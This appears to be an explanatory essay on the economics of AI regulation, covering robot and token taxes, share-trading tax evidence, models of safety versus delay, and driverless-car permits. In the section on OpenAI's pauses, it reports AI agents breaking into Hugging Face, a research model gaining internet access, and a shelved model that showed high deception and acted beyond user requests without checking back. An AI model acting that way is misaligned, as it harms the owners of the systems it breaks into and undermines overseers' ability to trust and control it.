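Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimated the efficient tax on robots from measurements of how robots had affected American wages, without assuming how robots and people work together. Their April 2022 draft put the tax between 3.78% and 6.42%. The published study lowered the range to 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. In a simple version of their model, the best tax falls as robots get cheaper, even though inequality rises.

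These rates are for industrial robots, and the reasoning behind them depends on whom the machine replaces. An agent that replaces call center staff resembles the robots in both studies. If agents mainly replaced well-paid programmers and lawyers, a tax would protect high earners, and the same theory could favor a subsidy. Economists would need to know how agents affect wages before they could confidently set a rate.

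### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the right tax depends on how far automation has gone. In their stage 1, AI takes over more and more work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and consume a growing share of it, for example by building more data centers.

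Wages become a poor source of revenue during stage 1. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the most a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how much people cut their hours when a tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets a third of income, the maximum is 50% of output. If capital's share rises to 80%, the maximum falls to about 18%, and at 90% it is below 10%. (These are ceilings, and reaching them would take tax rates of 75% or more.)

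Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption in stage 1. They would accept a token tax on a household's chatbot, but not on AI that a factory or laboratory uses. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the same case for general readers and compares a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Brookings, which published both versions, disclosed that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no say in the analysis. A business exemption would suit Anthropic, which sells mostly to companies, but the argument for it is more than 50 years old.

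Exempting business inputs makes much less sense for a tax meant to reduce harm, which Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out of their analysis. If a hospital's agent leaked patients' records, its token use would still be exempt because the agent is a business input.

In stage 2, a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital that AI systems control. They treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. With fast growth and another plausible assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate is about 11%. On $10 trillion of AI capital, these rates would raise $400 billion and $1.1 trillion a year, respectively.

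Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, raises a more basic doubt about whether AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them. The calculation is useful only if governments keep enough power to collect the tax.

There is little sign that even stage 1 has progressed much so far. Muresianu points out in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that labor's share of net income in the US has stayed around 70% since 1940. That is a good reason not to replace taxes on wages yet, but it is weak evidence that the share will stay there as AI improves.

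### What a token measures

Token count is a poor base for a corrective tax, because a trivial task can use far more tokens than a dangerous one. Comparing wholesalers' prices might take 200,000 tokens, while an instruction to delete a customer database might take only 20. The tax on the price comparison would then be 10,000 times as high, whatever the rate.

Academic supporters of the token tax don't really claim otherwise. Irwin and colleagues want it mainly to raise revenue and to give countries without AI companies a share of the money. For those purposes, the tax has to track spending on AI, and it matters less that some tokens are dangerous and others trivial.

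However, providers can change the number of tokens without changing the work. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer represented a 1,000-token letter in 800 tokens, the provider could raise its price per token by 25% to charge customers the same, while a tax on the number of tokens would fall by a fifth. Irwin and colleagues aren't very worried about this, since they expect the tax to encourage more efficient tokenizers that save energy. They worry more that a provider could report whichever valid split of a text has the fewest tokens, which is one reason they propose audits.

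Taxing the price of tokens removes the counting problem but gives companies another way to avoid the tax. A software company could sell an office package for $50 a month and attribute only $5 of that to AI. The tax authority would have to work out what the AI part was worth. Representative Casar's bill partly addresses this with an alternative tax on AI revenue, but someone must still decide how much of the $50 is AI revenue.

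Companies can also avoid a token tax by running models on their own machines. One that spends $1 million a year on tokens might be able to run an open-weight model itself for $1.02 million. With a 3% tax, it would switch, wasting $20,000 to avoid $30,000 in tax. A business exemption would remove this incentive, and most households have neither the equipment nor enough usage to make switching worthwhile. The exemption is therefore the supporters' best reply, but it would eliminate the largest source of revenue.

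Foreign providers are a smaller problem for a consumer tax than they may seem. Diamond and Mirrlees's analysis implies that a country should tax foreign sales to consumers at the same rate as domestic ones and leave firms' imported inputs untaxed. The EU already requires foreign companies to charge VAT on digital services they sell to European consumers. Large providers would probably comply to keep their customers, though some small ones wouldn't.

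The political obstacles may be greater. The US threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over a token tax. They suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, as EU members did with data protection rules. To limit the damage to innovation, Irwin and colleagues would also consider delaying the tax until AI profits reach "transformative levels". A delay would protect young companies, but workers who lose their jobs before the tax takes effect would get nothing from it.

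### Share trading taxes in Sweden, France and Italy

No country has enough experience taxing agents' payments to show what would happen, but several have taxed share trades. Buyers and sellers of shares can often avoid these taxes by trading elsewhere or not trading, so the taxes are a hard test of whether a government can tax transactions.

| | Sweden, 1984–91 | France, since 2012 | Italy, since 2013 |
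|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on shares | 1% for buying and selling combined, 2% from July 1986 | 0.2% of purchases at first | 0.12% on exchanges and 0.22% elsewhere in the first year |
| Trading | More than half had moved to London by 1990 | Fell by about 10% | No clear change |
| Volatility | Didn't fall | No significant change | Rose somewhat |
| Revenue | Bond tax raised about 50 million kronor a year; 1.5 billion expected | About €0.7 billion in 2013, roughly half the forecast | Less than half of the expected €1 billion a year |

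Sweden's mistake was to tax trades that went through Swedish brokers, because investors could avoid the tax by using a broker in London. The economist Steven Umlauf found that after the rate doubled in 1986, 60% of trading in the 11 most heavily traded Swedish share classes moved to London. In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds at much lower rates, and bond trading fell by about 85% in the first week. The government had abolished both taxes by the end of 1991.

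France taxed purchases of shares in large French companies, wherever the buyer or broker was, so investors could no longer avoid the tax by using a foreign broker. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading fell by about 10% and that the market became somewhat less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade large amounts without moving the price. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk compared the taxed shares with those of smaller French companies and foreign companies on the same exchange, and found no significant effect on volatility. The tax raised €0.7 billion, which was disappointing but still a large sum, and did little harm to most of the market.

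Italy also taxed shares according to where the company was based. Giuseppe Cappelletti, Giovanni Guazzarotti and Pietro Tommasino found wider gaps between buying and selling prices, as well as the rise in volatility. James Tobin hoped a transaction tax would calm speculation, but there is little evidence from any of the three countries that it does. A tax can drive away speculators, but also traders who help keep prices stable.

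### How far agents' payments resemble share trades

A small percentage tax on agents' purchases of physical goods would probably change buying less than Sweden's tax changed share trading. The grocer still needs coffee after a 0.1% tax, and he can't move the order to London because the coffee has to reach his shop. This assumes he couldn't avoid the tax by having the agent prepare the order and then submitting it himself.

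Agents that buy data or computing time are more like share traders. They can often switch to a server in another country almost immediately, and they can compare after-tax prices across hundreds of suppliers. If the tax depended on where the seller was, as Sweden's depended on where the broker was, much of that business could move abroad.

France's approach would be hard to apply to agents. A few institutions record who owns a company's shares, so officials can follow a purchase even if it happens abroad. No similar record exists for most things an agent buys. Payment companies could collect the tax instead, but they would again have to tell agents from people.

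France's tax is also a poor model for slowing agents down. It applies to the net change in an investor's holdings over the day, so someone who buys and resells the same shares within minutes owes nothing. A separate Italian tax is a better model. It charges 0.02% on the value of orders that a trading program cancels or changes within half a second, if these make up more than 60% of its orders.

A similar rule for agents would tax disruptive behavior and spare completed purchases. An agent that reserves 20 hotel rooms and cancels 19 costs hotels money, while one that books a single room doesn't. But hotels can already charge a cancellation fee, so a government tax makes more sense when the people harmed can't charge anyone, such as when agents slow down a public booking service for everybody else.

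### Taxing income, capital or consumption instead

Many critics of AI taxes accept that governments may need more money if AI makes some people very rich and puts others out of work, but they would raise it with taxes that apply to every industry. The Tax Policy Center argues that a special AI tax is unlikely to both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because greatly reducing the use of AI would leave little to tax.

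Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, proposes a value-added tax to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax. It would tax the gains from AI when people spend them, without anyone deciding which products contain AI. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all US taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, so a tax that replaced only some of them could be much lower. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the government would have to return some of the revenue to them to avoid worsening inequality.

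Muresianu would also limit the corporate tax to profits above the normal return, the minimum that makes a project worthwhile to investors. A company would deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. At a 21% tax rate, the government would in effect pay 21% of the cost and take 21% of the proceeds, so a project that just broke even would bear no tax overall. An AI company with very little competition would still pay tax on its exceptional profits, but the tax would give it no reason to invest less.

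The Tax Policy Center puts more weight on taxing income from capital. Even in the most favorable scenario in a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP today to about 126% in 2056. Debt would be furthest below current projections if workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to a wealthy few. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, debt would fall below today's share of GDP. The government could also raise rates on corporate profits and capital gains, or end the rule that erases the income tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies.

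Taxing capital more heavily would discourage some investment, which is why Muresianu prefers to tax consumption. Weinzierl thinks economists give that effect too much weight. Most countries tax dividends, interest and profits, and Weinzierl suggests this helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. The argument is hard to test, but it would matter more if a few owners of AI companies captured most of the gains while millions lost their jobs.

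The critics' case depends on whether the current tax system is neutral. Ramzanali says that preferential tax policies helped pay for the AI boom. Muresianu argues that the tax code doesn't favor automation, because companies can deduct wages in full but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. His comparison leaves out payroll and income taxes on workers. In a 2020 study, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated the effective US tax rate at 25.5–33.5% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software.

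Borrowing can turn a low tax into a subsidy, as Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues about data centers. A company with other taxable profits might borrow $100 million at 6% interest to buy AI chips and get back exactly $106 million a year later. Before tax, it earns nothing. If it can deduct the chips immediately, it saves $21 million in tax now. A year later, it deducts the $6 million in interest and pays $21 million in tax on the remaining $100 million. The company has had the use of $21 million interest-free for a year, which is worth about $1.26 million.

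Congress could end this subsidy by letting companies deduct either the full cost of equipment immediately or the interest on the loan that paid for it, but not both. The rule would apply to delivery trucks bought with loans as well as AI chips, so it would meet the critics' demand for neutrality. It would also make some data centers unprofitable, but only those that depend on the subsidy for their profit.

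## How much safety is worth how much delay?

Testing agents before release can prevent harm, but it also delays their benefits. Suppose agents would bring $10 billion in benefits a year, and an extra year of testing would cut the probability of an irreversible $500 billion harm from p to p/2. The extra year would cost $10 billion and reduce the expected harm by $250 billion × p, so it is worthwhile if p is above 4%.

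The same calculation shows when to stop testing. If p starts at 10% and each year of testing halves it, the first year prevents $25 billion in expected harm and the second prevents $12.5 billion. A third year would prevent $6.25 billion, less than the delay would cost, so the agents should go on sale after two years, with a 2.5% risk remaining.

The case for delay is much weaker if someone can stop the harm once it starts. If regulators could limit the damage to $50 billion, a year of testing would be worth the delay only if p were above 40%. If they could limit it to $20 billion, testing would not be worth the delay at any probability.

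Delay is also useless if only real use can reveal the danger, because society gives up $10 billion in benefits that year and prevents no harm. In that case, a small release works better. Suppose 5% of customers get the agents for a year, harm rises in proportion to use, and the trial has an even chance of revealing the danger in time to fix it. Society gives up $9.5 billion in benefits and avoids $237.5 billion × p in expected harm, so the threshold is again 4%. But if a single copy could cause all the harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon, releasing it to 5% of customers could be nearly as dangerous as releasing it to everyone.

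Nobody can measure p for a disaster that has never happened. Two people who agree on every other number can still want opposite policies if one puts p at 1% and the other at 10%. Companies also have their own thresholds. A company that would earn $1 billion from a year of sales and could lose at most $20 billion in a disaster would spend the year testing instead of selling only if p were above 10%.

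### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology, and a disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one.

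In the main version of the model, an industry should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the industry's output with the new and old technology, so the left side is what the industry gains now. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The brackets contain the present value of what the industry would lose. δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

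Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and there is an even chance of being unable to switch back. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, from the same starting point. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the new technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%, and it produces 112.7 units for every 100 from the old one. An industry whose damage would equal its output gains 12.7 units by switching and faces an expected loss of 10.5, so it should switch. If the damage would be twice its output, the expected loss is 27.5, and it should wait.

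Full adoption takes about 40 years in this example, but almost 60 if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead. Faster growth slows adoption in the model partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. It also makes the distant future matter more compared with the next few years, so a short delay loses relatively little.

These numbers are a poor guide to how long anyone should wait to use today's agents. In the model, the new technology starts with no advantage over the old one, so adopting it brings no gain at first. If it started out 30% better, the least risky industries should adopt it immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the numbers are, and they assume that wider use does not make a disaster more likely to come to light.

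The model more strongly supports treating industries differently. Companies adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, and the most dangerous uses may come first if they are also the most profitable. Separate rules for each industry could let a grocery buy coffee through an agent now while a company that wants an agent to run a power grid waits.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

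In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. In his model, society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the higher standard of living.

Society should keep AI running as long as

g > m × v,

where g is the growth rate, m is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts v at about 6, so 10% growth outweighs a 1% risk. At a 2% risk, it would not be worth starting.

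As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption. They should stop running AI when v reaches 10, which happens sooner the faster extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, at another rate economists commonly assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

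Nobody knows which assumption would be right for people 50 times richer than they are today, so we can't use the model to decide how much risk to accept. It does show that fast growth alone is a weak reason to risk everyone's life, unless people have an almost unlimited appetite for consumption.

Longer lives are a better reason to accept some risk of extinction, and Jones also considers AI that makes medical discoveries. If it cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future by 1% a year, their remaining lives would be worth a third more to them. They would then accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%. This supports developing medical AI, but not taking the same risk with agents that do office work.

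Jones's basic model leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Tom Houlden extended Jones's paper by adding pauses to the choices. After fixing an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing the assumption about how people learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), regulators discover harm only if people use AI. The chance of discovering it in the first of two periods equals the share of possible use that regulators allow, so they learn nothing under a complete ban.

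Let b be the benefit of full use in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, p the probability that it is harmful, and β the value today of $1 in the next period. If regulators can withdraw AI after the first period, full use is worthwhile when

p < (1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.)

Suppose b is $10 billion, d is $40 billion and β is 0.95. Without learning, AI would be worth using only if p were below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%. At p = 30%, society expects to lose $2 billion in the first period, but it has a 70% chance of finding out that AI is safe and gaining $10 billion in the second. That chance is worth $6.65 billion today.

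If nobody can reverse the use of AI, full use from the start is best only when p is below about 15%. At 20%, regulators should begin with roughly two-thirds of full use and expand it if no harm appears. Even at 27%, where AI would not be worth using if regulators couldn't learn from early use, it is worth starting at a little under half of full use.

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that show up within days, such as duplicate coffee orders. But the model assumes that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period, so the argument is much less convincing for harms that take years to appear, such as workers losing their skills. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, he recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

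### A speed limit that changes

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the paper, a company discovers dangers both by expanding its technology and by waiting, and it can't undo an expansion. The regulator knows no more than the company. The company cares less than society does about harm to others, or gains more from success.

They prove that a cap on the scale of the technology in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the company might learn. An authority might let new agents make a million purchases a month, raise the limit to five million if losses stay low, and freeze it if they don't. The cap works because a company that stays below it probably has private evidence of danger, and society benefits from its caution. Taxing use below the cap would not improve the guaranteed result.

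Of the policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one a regulator would still want to keep once the company had started expanding. That matters because companies will test a rule they expect the government to abandon. But the proof doesn't give a figure for the cap. To set it, the regulator has to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, which again requires an estimate of the danger.

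### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best evidence on the harm delay can do, because human drivers kill so many people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never saved lives in the futures they modeled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

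The estimate depends on cars improving after their release, partly because companies learn from driving them. Kalra and Susan Paddock had shown in 2016 that testing alone could prove little about a car's safety. To be 95% confident that a car's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

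California used permits to let self-driving car companies learn on public roads. A company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer a service to the public. The state's utilities commission separately authorizes passenger rides. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

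On October 2, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Waymo kept operating, so San Francisco did not lose driverless rides. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

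Permits can't protect people in places that don't require them. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was operating without a permit. Uber then moved its cars to Arizona, where its fatal accident happened in 2018.

The published crash comparisons favor Waymo's cars by a wide margin, but the company produced or helped produce all of these:

| Who produced the figures | Miles without a driver | Result compared with human drivers |
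|---|---|---|
| Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| Waymo's safety website, through June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury |

The insurance comparison is the most reassuring, because Swiss Re can lose money if it misjudges risk. None of these totals is large enough to compare deaths, since human drivers would cause only about one death in 96 million miles. Company figures also warrant caution. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and it lost its permits the next month.

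Some faults appear only in use. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo could fix the whole fleet with an update, so this was the kind of reversible problem that Gans has in mind.

RAND's conclusion applies to agents only where the alternative to using them is also dangerous. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and halved the death rate for that tenth, a year's delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. If the coffee agent were delayed by a year, the grocer would spend an extra 20 minutes on each order during that year. A clinical agent for patients who can't get a doctor is more like the driverless car.

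### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

AI companies have recently begun to delay their own work. On August 18, 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

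The pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterward, while smaller runs continued. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

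OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Staff who can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert are supposed to pause the work.

A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August measures had included stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, so the first pause had evidently not solved the problem. Frontier training resumed without live internet access.

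On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to work around a limit instead of stopping to ask.

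OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long, but the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

Delays this short are worthwhile even if they reduce risk only slightly. In the example at the start, two weeks without agents would cost about $385 million. The delay would be worth that cost if it lowered the probability of the $500 billion harm by one in 1,300. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much its pauses reduced risk, but it would be hard to argue that they were too long.

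The company chose these delays itself, and its competitors didn't have to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that expects to lose customers during a pause has a reason to keep it short. A law requiring all developers to pause would weaken that reason, except where foreign rivals could ignore it.

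### Ways to shorten the wait

| Design | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Frequent harms that grow with use | Misses rare harms |
| Trial zone | Mistakes that supervisors can see and correct | Participants may not be typical |
| Fast-track approval | Agents with little power to do harm | Companies try to qualify for it |
| Automatic expiry | Rules based on early guesses | A useful rule may lapse |

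**Staged release** means giving an agent to more people as evidence builds up. Suppose an agent makes a $500 mistake once in 10,000 purchases. A first stage of 30,000 purchases would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, and the mistakes would cost about $1,500. Releasing the agent for 10 million purchases at once would cost about $500,000. But if the mistake happened once in 10 million purchases, the first stage would almost certainly miss it.

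The choice of early customers also matters. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Carefully chosen customers are less likely to misuse the model, so their use reveals little about how the public would misuse it. Approving customers one by one also gives officials the kind of discretion that critics of licensing fear.

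**Trial zones**, often called regulatory sandboxes, let companies operate under relaxed rules and close supervision, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. In 2020, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies admitted to the UK's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital. That suggests sandboxes help small companies, but it doesn't show that they protect customers.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a theoretical case for sandboxes over corrective taxes. Regulators would decide whether a system could go straight to the public or needed a trial, and after a trial they would either release or withdraw it. Taxes fall short because developers and regulators disagree about the risk, and regulators can't observe what developers believe. Suppose an agent could cause a disaster that does $1 billion in harm, and its developer would owe the full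 amount. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay $1 million and will release the agent to earn $10 million. A regulator who puts the chance at 5% expects $50 million in harm and would want a trial first. Evidence from the trial may settle the disagreement.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) proposes combining a fixed tax on risky research with a firm limit on experiments. Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" for a different policy, in which low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and high-risk ones wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation whenever companies bear only part of the damage.

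Fast-track approval saves the most time when most applicants are harmless. Suppose every agent waits 12 months for a license, but 90 out of 100 have low spending limits and no access to other people's records. If the authority cleared those 90 in a month, the average wait would fall to about two months, and the riskiest 10 would get the same scrutiny as before. Companies would design agents to qualify, which is fine if the agents really are limited. The authority would have to withdraw fast-track approval when an update gave an agent new powers.

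**Automatic expiry** limits the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. A licensing law that costs $1 billion a year and lapses after three years can waste at most $3 billion, unless lawmakers renew it out of habit. But such a law can also lapse because Congress is deadlocked, even if agents have proved dangerous.

Lawmakers could make a license requirement expire based on evidence instead of on a set date. For example, the requirement for a type of shopping agent could end after 30,000 closely checked purchases without an unauthorized payment. Regulators could then be 95% confident that such payments occurred less than once in 10,000 purchases. This would give companies a reason to collect the evidence quickly, though regulators would have to choose which purchases to check.
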